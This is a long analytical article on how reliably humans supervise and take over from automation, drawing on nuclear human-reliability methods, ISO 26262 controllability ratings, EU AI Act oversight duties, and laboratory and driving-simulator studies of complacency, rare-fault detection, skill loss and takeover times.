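Actions in the same area of the screen tended to be more dependent than actions in different areas, as expected. More surprisingly, dependence was also higher when the two actions were of different types, such as a diagnosis followed by an execution. Yang and Park suggest that such pairs may be two stages of one continuous task. They call the analysis preliminary. It shows that researchers could measure dependence, but the counts are too small to provide weights to replace the old ones.

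The NRC takes a different approach in IDHEAS, a newer family of methods whose general framework appeared in 2021. The analyst works out how the first failure changes the circumstances of the next action. For example, a crew that has misdiagnosed a leak may have less time for the next step and may misread the evidence that would have corrected the mistake. This takes more work than picking one of five levels, but it explains why the second failure depends on the first.

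### Do the numbers match what crews do?

One objection to these calculations is that much of their basis is expert judgement. Boring and Blackman (2007), in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, acknowledged that the SPAR-H manual did not clearly explain where its multipliers came from. They traced most of them to THERP, which itself drew heavily on its creators' judgement. In 1982 and 1983 the NRC issued reports on how to obtain error probabilities by asking experts. Experts may be well informed, but repeating an estimate in a later handbook adds no evidence for it.

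Some evaluations don't address the objection. One NRC report compared various methods with the agency's own 2005 good-practice guidance. Such a comparison can show that a method leads analysts to consider training, timing and dependence, but it can't show whether an estimated error probability of 0.01 should have been 0.1.

Two later projects compared predictions with how people actually performed. *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014), by Forester, Dang and colleagues, summarizes the international project, in which 14 licensed crews handled emergencies in a control-room simulator at Halden in Norway. The scenarios included a ruptured tube in a steam generator and a loss of the water supply that cools the reactor, each in a simple and a more complicated version. Without seeing the results, about a dozen teams of analysts used different methods to predict which actions would give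 crews trouble and how often crews would fail.

The methods were better at predicting which actions were hard than at estimating how often crews would fail. Most correctly predicted that the complicated versions would be harder. But their probabilities for the same action often differed by a factor of ten or more, and some underestimated how often crews would fail at the hardest actions. No method was consistently the best. Some analyses also gave a reasonable probability for the wrong reason, predicting trouble with one part of a task when the crews struggled with another.

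*The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (2016), by Forester, Liao and colleagues, used crews at an American plant's simulator and gave the same method to more than one team of analysts to see how much of the disagreement came from the analysts. A good deal of it did, and teams using the same method reached different figures largely because they had imagined the emergency unfolding differently and so disagreed about what the crew would find difficult. More precise multipliers would not remove these differences.

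Neither study could settle whether the small probabilities are right. If the true failure rate for some action were 19%, 14 crews out of 14 would still succeed about one time in 20, so a result with no failures can't rule out a rate that high. It would be consistent with a rate of one in ten or one in 10,000. To produce enough failures to study, the researchers also counted a crew as failing if it missed a time limit, even when a slow response might not have damaged a real plant.

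Defenders of the methods reply that the ranking of actions by error probability often matters most. A plant manager who can improve only three procedures needs to know which actions are most likely to go wrong, and an error that makes every estimate five times too low doesn't change their order. The benchmarking results give this reply some support, since the methods often separated easy actions from hard ones. The support is weaker where actions differ only slightly in difficulty or where analysts have misunderstood the scenario.

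Adjustable autonomy often needs the absolute probability of human error, though, because software that decides whether to ask a person has to compare the person's error probability with its own. An estimate that may be wrong by a factor of ten can easily reverse the result. The methods are therefore more useful for comparing two designs for the same handover than for deciding whether to involve a person at all.

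### How ISO 26262 classifies drivers' ability to cope

Car engineers usually don't calculate an error probability for each driver action. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, they instead rate how well drivers could cope if a system malfunctioned. This rating is called controllability, which *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as the ability to avoid a specified harm through the driver's timely reactions. Engineers also rate each hazardous event for severity (how badly people could be hurt) and exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the event could happen).

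Controllability has four classes. C0 means controllable in general. C1 means that at least 99% of drivers or other road users could usually avoid harm, C2 means that at least 90% could, and C3 means that fewer than 90% could.

The three ratings together determine how rigorously engineers must develop and test the system, on a scale from A to D, with D the strictest. For a hazard with the highest severity and exposure, C3 leads to D, C2 to C and C1 to B. With C0, the standard assigns no level. Rating drivers too optimistically therefore reduces the safety work required on the machine, so a mistake about drivers can weaken the protection expected from both the driver and the machine.

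A note in ISO 26262 directs engineers to assume that the driver is fit to drive (not tired, for example), has a licence and obeys the law, including the duty to take care around others. The standard therefore assumes the alertness, skill and discipline that a handover needs. This was fairly reasonable for a brake fault in an ordinary car, whose driver is already driving, but it is less reasonable for a Level 3 car, whose user may have spent the past hour watching a film.

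*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* proposes broadening controllability for cars that don't rely on a driver. It would add "transferability", the system's own ability to fall back to a safe state, and "predictability", how well people outside the car can anticipate what it will do. This suits Levels 4 and 5, but Level 3 still needs an estimate of what the person in the driver's seat can manage.

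### What 20 successful drivers prove

Engineers can support a controllability rating by testing drivers. The usual test comes from a voluntary code of practice for driver-assistance systems, written by RESPONSE, a project funded by the European Commission. Twenty drivers go through a scenario, and all 20 must cope with it to pass. ISO 26262 accepts a pass as evidence for a C2 rating.

If a proportion p of all drivers can handle the scenario, the chance that 20 drivers chosen at random all succeed is p²⁰. If p is 85%, that chance is 0.85²⁰, or about 4%. Because this is below 5%, a test in which all 20 drivers succeed lets engineers claim with 95% confidence that at least 85% of drivers can handle the scenario. The exact limit is about 86%, which is still below the 90% that defines C2.

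To claim a success rate p with 95% confidence after n successes and no failures, n must be large enough that

$$p^n \le 0.05$$

| Claimed success rate | Drivers needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 85% | 19 |
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

Meeting the 99% threshold for C1 would thus take 299 drivers with no failures, or 473 with one. ISO 26262 accepts that testing for C1 may not be feasible because of the number of people involved, so this more favourable rating usually has to rest on other arguments.

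The test also often fails fairly good systems. If 95% of drivers can handle the scenario, a group of 20 has only a 36% chance of passing. A manufacturer whose system fails may reasonably improve it and test again. But if the changes make no difference and p is still 85%, five attempts give an 18% chance of at least one pass. Anyone reading the result needs to know how many groups of drivers were tested before one passed.

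All these figures assume that the drivers tested resemble those who will meet the situation on the road. Suppose every awake driver succeeds, but one in 50 drivers is asleep when a real takeover request comes and doesn't wake in time. Then only 98% succeed, even if every alert volunteer passes the test. Testing more alert volunteers would make the estimate for alert drivers more precise, but it still wouldn't account for drivers who are asleep.

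"Success" also needs a definition. *Expert-based controllability assessment of control transitions from automated to manual driving* (Naujoks, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2018) describes how trained raters can score videos of takeovers from 1 to 10. The rater first checks for a collision, a car leaving the road or a loss of control, any of which scores 10, "not controllable". If none occurred, the rater checks whether the driver endangered anyone, which scores 7 to 9 depending on how close the danger came and how drastically the driver had to respond. Driving errors such as crossing a lane marking or braking too late score 4 to 6, minor imprecisions such as steering with one hand score 2 or 3, and a perfect takeover scores 1.

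The score applies to the driver, the situation and the system together. If the takeover request comes so late that the driver has to brake hard, the rater records an error even though no driver could have done better. This is sensible because the test is meant to judge whether the handover works, not to allocate blame. Naujoks and colleagues also avoid relying on takeover time alone, because drivers with a longer time budget may respond later but more smoothly.

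Two manufacturers could still report the same result while using different pass marks. A near crash that hurts nobody scores 9, and an engineer who counts only a 10 as failure would count it as a success. Judging whether a situation was dangerous is also partly subjective, which Naujoks and colleagues regard as an advantage because raters can adapt to each scenario. But this subjectivity makes a claim of 20 successes out of 20 hard to interpret without knowing the pass mark.

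EUCAR (2022), the European car makers' research association, has published a code for automated driving that succeeds the RESPONSE code. It has separate sections on driver monitoring, trust and misuse, differences between users, and controllability. The first three would be unnecessary if drivers could be assumed to be attentive.

### The EU AI Act's human overseers

The European Union's AI Act addresses the same problem by imposing legal duties. It applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those used to select job applicants or decide who receives public benefits. Its oversight articles largely exclude cars and aircraft because these have their own regulations, including UN vehicle rules on takeover requests.

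Article 14 applies mainly to the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to stop the system safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

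Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Authority matters because a clerk who spots a wrong recommendation can do little if only a manager may overrule it. The deployer must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it may present a serious risk.

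These duties cover skill and discipline better than availability and alertness. Neither article mentions fatigue, specifies how quickly an overseer must respond, or limits how many decisions one person may supervise. Neither sets an acceptable error probability or a test comparable to the one with 20 drivers. A regulator could argue that an exhausted overseer with ten seconds per case can't oversee "effectively", but the deployer has much room to interpret that word.

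For some systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in law enforcement and border control. If each person wrongly confirms one false match in 100, two independent checks would let through one in 10,000. With high dependence between the checks, as THERP defines it, about one in 200 would get through. Two officers who look at the same pair of images with the same computer-generated score beside them may satisfy the rule's wording but gain little from the second check.

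The oversight duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *The National Law Review*, July 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already subject to EU safety law.

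## Laboratory studies of monitoring and skill loss

ISO 26262 assumes an attentive and capable driver, and the AI Act relies on human overseers to notice malfunctions. Psychologists usually test these assumptions by giving people a simulated machine to supervise, making it fail and counting the failures they catch. Other studies examine whether people who have come to rely on a machine can still do the work without it.

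### Monitoring alongside other tasks

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simple simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any malfunction it missed. The routine's reliability (the percentage of malfunctions it detected) stayed constant at a high or low level in some conditions and switched between the two levels every ten minutes in others.

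After about 20 minutes, participants were much worse at catching the routine's failures when its reliability was constant. Since the constant conditions included a routine that was steadily poor, people may stop checking a machine because it always behaves the same way, not only because it performs well.

When monitoring was the only task, however, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied. The failures were therefore visible enough, and people with other tasks missed them because they were attending to the steering and the fuel. The efficient detection seems to conflict with the half-hour limit on vigilance that Bainbridge cited. But an experiment has to include enough failures to measure detection, so its participants have more to look out for than someone supervising a system that fails once a year.

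People can also fail to check a machine's advice. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe two earlier studies in which participants supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid offered a diagnosis, which participants could check by opening the relevant readings. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 21% of participants followed it in one study and 75% in the other. Most of those who followed it had not opened all the readings needed to check it, but some had.

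In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues found signs that some people who opened the contradictory readings discounted them, while others looked at them without taking them in. A record of which screens an operator opened, like a handwritten log, can therefore overstate how much the operator checked.

Training only partly reduces complacency and overreliance on automation. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) concludes that complacency affects experts as well as novices, that simple practice doesn't overcome it, and that training and instructions can't prevent people from relying too much on automated advice. However, Manzey and colleagues report that participants who had seen an automated aid fail during training were less inclined to accept its diagnoses unchecked. A failure also affected participants' behaviour more strongly than a period of reliable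 service did. Showing operators a failure is therefore probably more effective than warning them that one could occur, though it doesn't eliminate the problem.

### When faults are rare

An operator who is looking carefully may still miss a fault because faults are rare. The best evidence comes from visual search, in which people look for a target among distracting objects. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, simulated baggage screening by having people look for a tool in overlapping, semi-transparent pictures. When the proportion of pictures containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate (the share of targets that people fail to report) rose fourfold, according to the summary in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Having fewer targets would not by itself raise this rate.

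In a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The research paper on the game, *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), reports that detection closely followed the logarithm of frequency, which means that each tenfold drop in frequency lowered the detection rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

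These results complicate the use of error probabilities in reliability analysis. For example, an operator might miss 5% of faults (an invented figure) in a test where half the cases contain one. If only 1% of cases at work contain a fault, and the miss rate rises as it did in the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, the operator will miss 20% of faults at work. An analyst who used the test result would expect the operator to catch 95% of faults instead of 80%.

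Searching images is not quite the same as supervising automation. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that classic vigilance experiments use brief signals, whereas a screener's image stays on display until the screener moves on. Some automation failures also persist, such as a wrong diagnosis that remains on the screen, but others are brief and give the operator no second chance to look. However, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites evidence that the effect extends beyond the original task to trained radiologists and airport screeners, and to drivers looking for road hazards.

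Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. An early explanation was that people who rarely see a target become readier to answer "no". In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) argued that people had seen the targets but pressed the wrong key out of habit, so letting them correct hasty answers would easily reduce the misses. With realistic X-ray images of luggage, however, people still missed more targets when targets were rare, even if they could correct their answers. Eye-tracking studies have since found that people often don't look directly at a rare target, and sometimes look at it but reject it.

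In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation for why people miss rare targets. They asked people to find a coloured T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T was present in 10% of displays for 27 participants and in half for 33. After a quarter of the displays, participants said whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. When their minds had wandered, they were less accurate and took longer to decide that a target was absent. Haste alone would not explain the slower responses. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the rare-target effect.

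This makes the problem look more like a lapse of alertness than a bias towards answering "no". But participants worked online on their own computers, so the researchers could not see what else they were doing and relied on self-reports to measure mind wandering. The researchers also did not control whose mind wandered, so another factor, such as general boredom, could have caused both the wandering and the misses.

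One remedy is to add artificial targets so that people stay in practice. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that increased detection interspersed short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, but it also led to more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting artificial cases did no better than having two people screen each image.

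*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that adding known targets with feedback reduced misses. When people searched for two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often it appeared among the added cases. An employer could use this method to keep screeners alert to guns and knives, but it is less promising for supervisors of automation, who are there partly to catch faults that nobody anticipated.

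### Taking over after the automation fails

An operator who notices a failure still has to work out what to do. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied this step in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Their participants did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions from stored rules, and kept varying amounts of control. When the program failed, those with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide. People who had kept more control lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris concluded that awareness probably fell mainly because people went from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

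Later experiments did not always produce consistent results, so researchers combined them. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) describes the meta-analysis of 18 studies that the same group published in 2014. The degree of automation (DOA) rises when software does more of a given step or takes over later steps in the sequence of gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The "lumberjack effect" is the prediction that more automation improves performance while the automation works but worsens it when the automation fails, just as taller trees fall harder.

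The meta-analysis ranked the conditions within each study by degree of automation and by performance, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau. Tau is +1 if more automation always goes with better performance, −1 if it always goes with worse performance, and 0 if there is no consistent direction.

| Outcome | Studies with data | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
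| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The navigation experiment by Endsley and Kiris was among the clearest cases, with a tau of −0.84 for both performance after failure and situation awareness.

Tau measures how consistent the direction of an effect is, not its size, so −0.34 does not mean that performance fell by a third. The researchers also counted any difference that was not statistically significant as a tie, which makes small experiments appear to show no effect. On the other hand, they used one-sided tests, which detect an effect only in the predicted direction. With ordinary two-sided tests, the benefit in routine work would still be clear, but the two negative effects would narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold for significance. Most participants were students.

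The meta-analysis found the worst effects when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. Among studies of this change, the average tau for performance after a breakdown was −0.90. A plausible explanation is that people who choose actions themselves have to keep thinking about the situation. But the average comes from only two studies, both by the same research group.

One of the two was the 2012 paper by Manzey and colleagues, but its results put the boundary in a slightly different place. In its first experiment, 56 engineering students supervised the life-support system while doing two other tasks. Some worked without help, while others had an aid that diagnosed faults, an aid that also recommended repairs, or an aid that carried out the repairs once the student agreed. Automation improved performance and reduced workload. Only students whose aid carried out the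 repairs had trouble returning to manual work, even though the aid that just recommended repairs was already past the supposed boundary.

Manzey and colleagues also describe an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues (2002) with the opposite result. Participants coped better with a breakdown after using an aid that acted unless they vetoed it than after using one that only recommended actions. They had apparently spent more time checking the veto aid's diagnoses, perhaps because each veto had a deadline. Differences in time pressure and practice make this result hard to interpret, but it suggests that people can stay involved with highly automated software if something prompts them to examine what it is about to do.

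### Professional crews in a realistic control room

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the same predictions with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room. Eight crews followed plant procedures on paper or with a computerised system that offered three degrees of automation. Situation awareness rose with automation, contrary to the prediction. Jamieson and Skraaning did not find the expected reduction in workload or the expected harm to performance after a failure, and concluded that designers should be cautious about applying findings from simple tasks to complex work.

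| | Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | Jamieson and Skraaning |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 56 engineering students | Eight licensed crews |
| Work | Supervising a small simulated system, with two side tasks | Carrying out realistic procedures in a control room |
| Automation | Diagnosing, recommending or repairing | Computerised procedures |
| What failed | The automated aid | A valve in the plant |
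| Performance after failure | Worse with the most automated aid | No significant effect of automation |

Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, mainly because the failure in the scenarios was a plant valve that did not close, while the computerised procedures kept working. Software that helps a crew manage faults might well make a stuck valve easier to deal with, but the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when that software stops or gives wrong advice.

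They also objected to the measure of situation awareness, in which operators judged after each scenario how important various plant readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open, and taking over requires knowledge of the plant's actual state. The study also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether gains in normal work offset any losses during a failure.

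With only eight crews, the study could also have missed a real effect. Suppose more automation made four in five crews worse at handling the fault. A sign test, which looks only at whether each crew did better or worse, would give a significant result only if all eight did worse, which would happen 17% of the time. A test that used the size of each difference could detect the effect more often, but eight crews would still be a small sample. The operators rated themselves as further out of the loop with more automation, and Wickens and colleagues thought Jamieson and Skraaning had given these ratings too little weight.

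In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism and kept their sceptical conclusion. They saw no reason to dismiss a null result as uninformative, and suspected that the effect is trivially small outside the laboratory. In reply to another critic, David Kaber, they argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so data from one can't predict performance in the other. If that is right, results from one nuclear simulator are also a weak guide to performance on a flight deck.

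*The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) uses three aviation events to argue that the usual definition of automation failure is too narrow. Automation can run exactly as designed and still do harm because a faulty sensor feeds it bad data. The paper's critics use a definition that would leave out many such cases. But a broad definition groups together events that leave the operator with very different amounts of help from the automation. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, observes that the concept of automation failure becomes less useful as the boundaries of the system expand.

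For handovers, it seems more useful to ask what support the operator still has after the failure. A crew dealing with a stuck valve has lost little if its procedures still work, but a driver whose car stops steering itself has lost the automation that was doing the steering. The nuclear study is therefore evidence that more automation need not harm skilled crews when their support keeps working, but it provides much less evidence about sudden, complete withdrawal of the automation.

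The two sides agree that researchers need more studies of professionals in realistic settings, but professionals are hard to recruit in large numbers. The NRC has tried to get around this with three large experiments on how to use novices to study common control-room tasks, and has since added formerly licensed operators. This may separate the effect of expertise from that of task complexity, since most comparisons so far have varied both at once.

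### What pilots and doctors retain

Bainbridge expected manual control skills to fade without practice. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested this in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). Sixteen airline pilots flew routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, using different amounts of automation. Their control of the aircraft and scanning of the instruments were mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more frequent and more serious trouble with the thinking required for manual flight, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next and recognising a failed instrument.

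Pilots whose thoughts strayed more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these thinking tasks. This fits the idea that active supervision preserves some skill, but the study can't rule out the reverse, that pilots who were already weaker at navigation found it harder to stay interested. The researchers had no earlier test of the same pilots, so they could measure the pilots' current skill but not how much they had lost. The pilots had also learned to fly by hand before relying on automation, so the study doesn't address Bainbridge's worry about a generation that never gets that experience.

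Automation can also demand new skills. *What Do We Tell the Drivers?* (Casner and Hutchins, 2019) describes pilots who sometimes struggled to pay attention and manage distractions when working with automation, often because the automation itself distracted them. It also reports that pilots needed to know more about how the automation worked than expected. An operator may therefore keep an old skill and still lack the knowledge needed to take over from a particular machine.

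A study of Polish hospitals suggests that doctors' performance without AI can change within months of its introduction. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined records from four centres that had started using AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can develop into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648.

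This was a before-and-after comparison of hospital records, so it can't show that using the AI caused the fall. The two periods involved different patients. The association remained after a statistical adjustment for characteristics such as age and sex, but the adjustment could not correct for differences that the records didn't capture. There was no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI and might have shown the same decline. The doctors were also busier in the second period, when the total number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Hurried or tired doctors may find fewer growths whether or not they have been exposed to AI.

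Even if the AI did contribute, loss of skill is only one possible reason. The doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and three months is a short time in which to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They may instead have become used to a highlighted box marking where to look, and searched less carefully without it. If so, the problem was attention, and retraining them to recognise growths would not help much.

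### Where the assumptions fail

The assumption that an operator will stay alert is safest when the operator is rested, has only one thing to watch and sees it go wrong fairly often. Mature automated systems tend to fail rarely, so their supervisors have a long record of steady behaviour to rely on and little reason to expect a fault. Supervisors usually take on other tasks as well, because monitoring leaves them with little to do. A test session with several failures in an hour will therefore tend to make supervisors look more alert than they will be in service, even before accounting for tiredness from the monitoring itself.

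The assumption that operators keep their skills is more secure for practised movements than for knowing where they are, what has failed and what to do next. Loss of skill is therefore easy to overlook in a test. A pilot can fly smoothly to the wrong place, so a test of takeovers has to examine the operator's decisions as well as their handling of the controls. It also has to include cases in which the software gives wrong advice or becomes completely unavailable, because a crew that handles a stuck valve well with a working assistant may not do so without it.

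## Driving experiments on takeover time and quality

Researchers have run well over a hundred experiments on how people take over from an automated car. Nearly all use a driving simulator, and most follow a similar plan. The participant lets the car drive itself and turns to another task, such as reading or a phone call. The car then requests a takeover because its software can't handle something ahead, often a stopped vehicle in the lane. The researchers record how soon the participant acts and what happens next.

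In *Highly automated driving*, Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025) had each participant follow another car at 110 km/h on a simulated dual carriageway while reading scrolling text on a side screen. After about six minutes the text stopped. Two seconds later the takeover request sounded as the car in front moved left, revealing a stationary vehicle eight seconds ahead. Two faster cars were approaching in the left lane, and three seconds after the request the first was in the driver's blind spot. The driver could move between the two cars, slow down and change lanes behind both, or stop.

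Of the 113 drivers in the analysis, 50 hit another vehicle, mainly the first of the two faster cars. The drivers who crashed had therefore usually responded to the takeover request, perhaps quickly, but steered around the obstacle into a car they had overlooked or misjudged.

### Time and quality

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on takeovers. Researchers usually measure takeover time up to the moment the steering wheel turns more than two degrees or the brake pedal moves more than 10% of its travel. Some measure only until the driver's hands return to the wheel, which is less informative because the time drivers need to get physically ready hardly varies between situations.

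Takeover quality describes how the driver handles the car after taking over. Researchers measure it in several ways, each of which can mislead if used alone.

| Measure | What it records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum time to collision | The shortest time in which the car would have hit something at its current speed | Slamming on the brakes improves it, but a car behind may not stop in time |
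| Braking and steering force | How abruptly the driver acts | A gentle response may be too weak |
| Lane position | How far the car strays from its path | A car can stay neatly in its lane and hit the obstacle |
| Crashes | Whether the car hit anything | A near miss counts as a success |

A car moving at 30 metres per second towards a stationary vehicle 60 metres away has a time to collision of two seconds. Some researchers treat a long minimum time to collision as a sign of a good takeover, while others object that drivers often achieve it by braking abruptly. Liang and colleagues counted 38 measures of takeover outcomes and found no generally accepted standard, so experiments can reach opposite conclusions about the same question.

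Drivers can respond quickly but poorly because grabbing the wheel requires very little understanding of the road. Schnebelen and colleagues describe an experiment in which a harder secondary task did not delay the return of drivers' hands to the wheel but made their takeovers significantly worse. Drivers also act sooner when they have less time. In a 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers took over in an average of 2.10 seconds with a time budget of five seconds and 2.89 seconds with a budget of seven. In experiments with short budgets, drivers have often responded quickly but dangerously, for example by braking or steering severely.

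A driver who takes longer to resume control may be checking the mirrors or getting into a better driving position. Average takeover time can therefore fall either because drivers are better prepared or because they are in more danger.

### Two averages

Liang and colleagues compare two averages from earlier work. One is 2.72 seconds, from 520 "takeover cases" in the literature that range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the other is 1.14 seconds, from 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. They take the difference as evidence that real cars and simulators can give substantially different results, but the two datasets also differ in several other ways, according to the original papers.

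The first average, 2.72 seconds, comes from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Each of its 520 cases is the mean or median takeover time for all the participants in one experimental condition, so the fastest and slowest individuals lie outside the range. A condition with 20 participants counts as much as one with 100. The highest figure comes from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so the average driver took over with about 40 seconds left.

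The manufacturers' figures come from *"Human" Problems in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi, 2019), which analysed tests of autonomous cars in California between 2014 and 2017. The four manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculated the overall average of 1.14 seconds themselves. It must give more weight to manufacturers that reported more takeovers, because a simple average of four figures with that minimum and maximum would be at least about 1.4 seconds. The 1.14 seconds therefore mostly reflects companies whose drivers took over often and quickly.

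Test drivers have good reasons to respond quickly, since their job is to watch the road and they expect failures, which the test is partly meant to find. Volunteers in a simulator are often reading or playing a game when the request comes, and they know that a crash won't hurt anyone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this low sense of risk may discourage fast responses. The manufacturers may also have measured takeover time in different ways.

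The average of 1.14 seconds is therefore weak evidence about users of Level 3 cars, who are allowed to stop watching the road. The 2.72-second figure comes from people in a more relevant role, but mostly in simulators, since only five of the 129 studies used a real car.

### How many drivers would be too late

Neither average shows how many drivers would fail to act within a time budget. Takeover times are usually right-skewed, with most drivers responding fairly quickly and a few taking much longer. Zhang and colleagues warn that accidents may come from extreme cases and that their results can't establish a safe time budget.

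An illustrative calculation shows how much the slow drivers matter. Suppose individual takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, so that their logarithms form a bell curve. Let the mean be 2.72 seconds and the standard deviation of the logarithms, σ, be 0.5. The probability that a driver has not acted by the end of a budget of B seconds is

$$P(T > B) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\ln B - \mu}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \mu = \ln 2.72 - \frac{\sigma^2}{2}$$

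where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With σ = 0.5, μ is about 0.876. For a seven-second budget, the fraction in brackets is about 2.14, which leaves 1.6% of drivers too late. For ten seconds it is about 2.85, which leaves 0.2%.

These percentages depend heavily on the assumed spread, even if the mean stays the same.

| Spread (σ) | Too late at 5 s | Too late at 7 s | Too late at 10 s |
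|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5% | 0.05% | less than 0.001% |
| 0.5 | 7.1% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.7 | 11.1% | 4.5% | 1.4% |

The middle row is plausible but not established. It implies a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, about half the mean. In one experiment listed by Liang and colleagues, young drivers who were reading before the takeover request had a similar relative spread, with a mean of 3.61 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.79. The spread was narrower in some other experiments. Zhang and colleagues found that a lognormal curve fitted their 520 condition averages better than a normal one, but this doesn't show that individual drivers' takeover times follow a lognormal curve, especially at the slow end.

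The calculation also counts drivers as on time if their first input comes just before the deadline, which would usually be too late to avoid a crash. Liang and colleagues describe a study that compared takeovers with three, four, five and six seconds left after the first input. Four seconds was the shortest time that met the researchers' limit on collisions. If drivers need those four seconds, they must act within three seconds when the budget is seven. In the middle row's distribution, 33% of drivers would miss that deadline, compared with 3.3% who would act too late with a ten-second budget. The 33% may be too high because drivers tend to act sooner in urgent situations, but those earlier actions may be worse, for the reasons given above.

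Zhang and colleagues note that the reported averages exclude participants who never responded. If one driver in 100 did not respond, for example because they were asleep, the share who fail to take over within ten seconds would be about 1.2% instead of 0.2%, and allowing more time would do little to reduce it.

### How much time to give

Seven seconds is a common time budget in experiments with distracted drivers. But Gold and colleagues found that drivers had low situation awareness with this budget, and in the studies that Liang and colleagues tabulate, the suggested budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds. Researchers disagree partly because they have different aims. Those who wanted takeovers to be both safe and efficient found 10 seconds acceptable, while another study reported that older people preferred 45 seconds over 15.

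Liang and colleagues divide the time budget into takeover time and a "takeover buffer", the time left after the driver's first input. In ten of the studies, the buffer, calculated as the suggested budget minus the typical takeover time, averaged 6.00 seconds, and takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds. They conclude that the best buffer may be two to three times the takeover time.

This conclusion is less certain than it looks because the six-second average partly reflects which budgets researchers chose to test. In eight of the ten studies, the researchers recommended the longest budget they had tested, the only one they had tested, or an even longer one. A researcher who compares four seconds with seven can recommend seven but can't discover that nine would be better.

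The review also proposes that outcomes follow an inverted U as the time budget increases. If the budget is much shorter than the takeover time, drivers overreact or crash. With more time, they can understand the situation and act smoothly, so outcomes improve up to a peak. Beyond the peak, outcomes gradually worsen because the takeover becomes inefficient and drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm.

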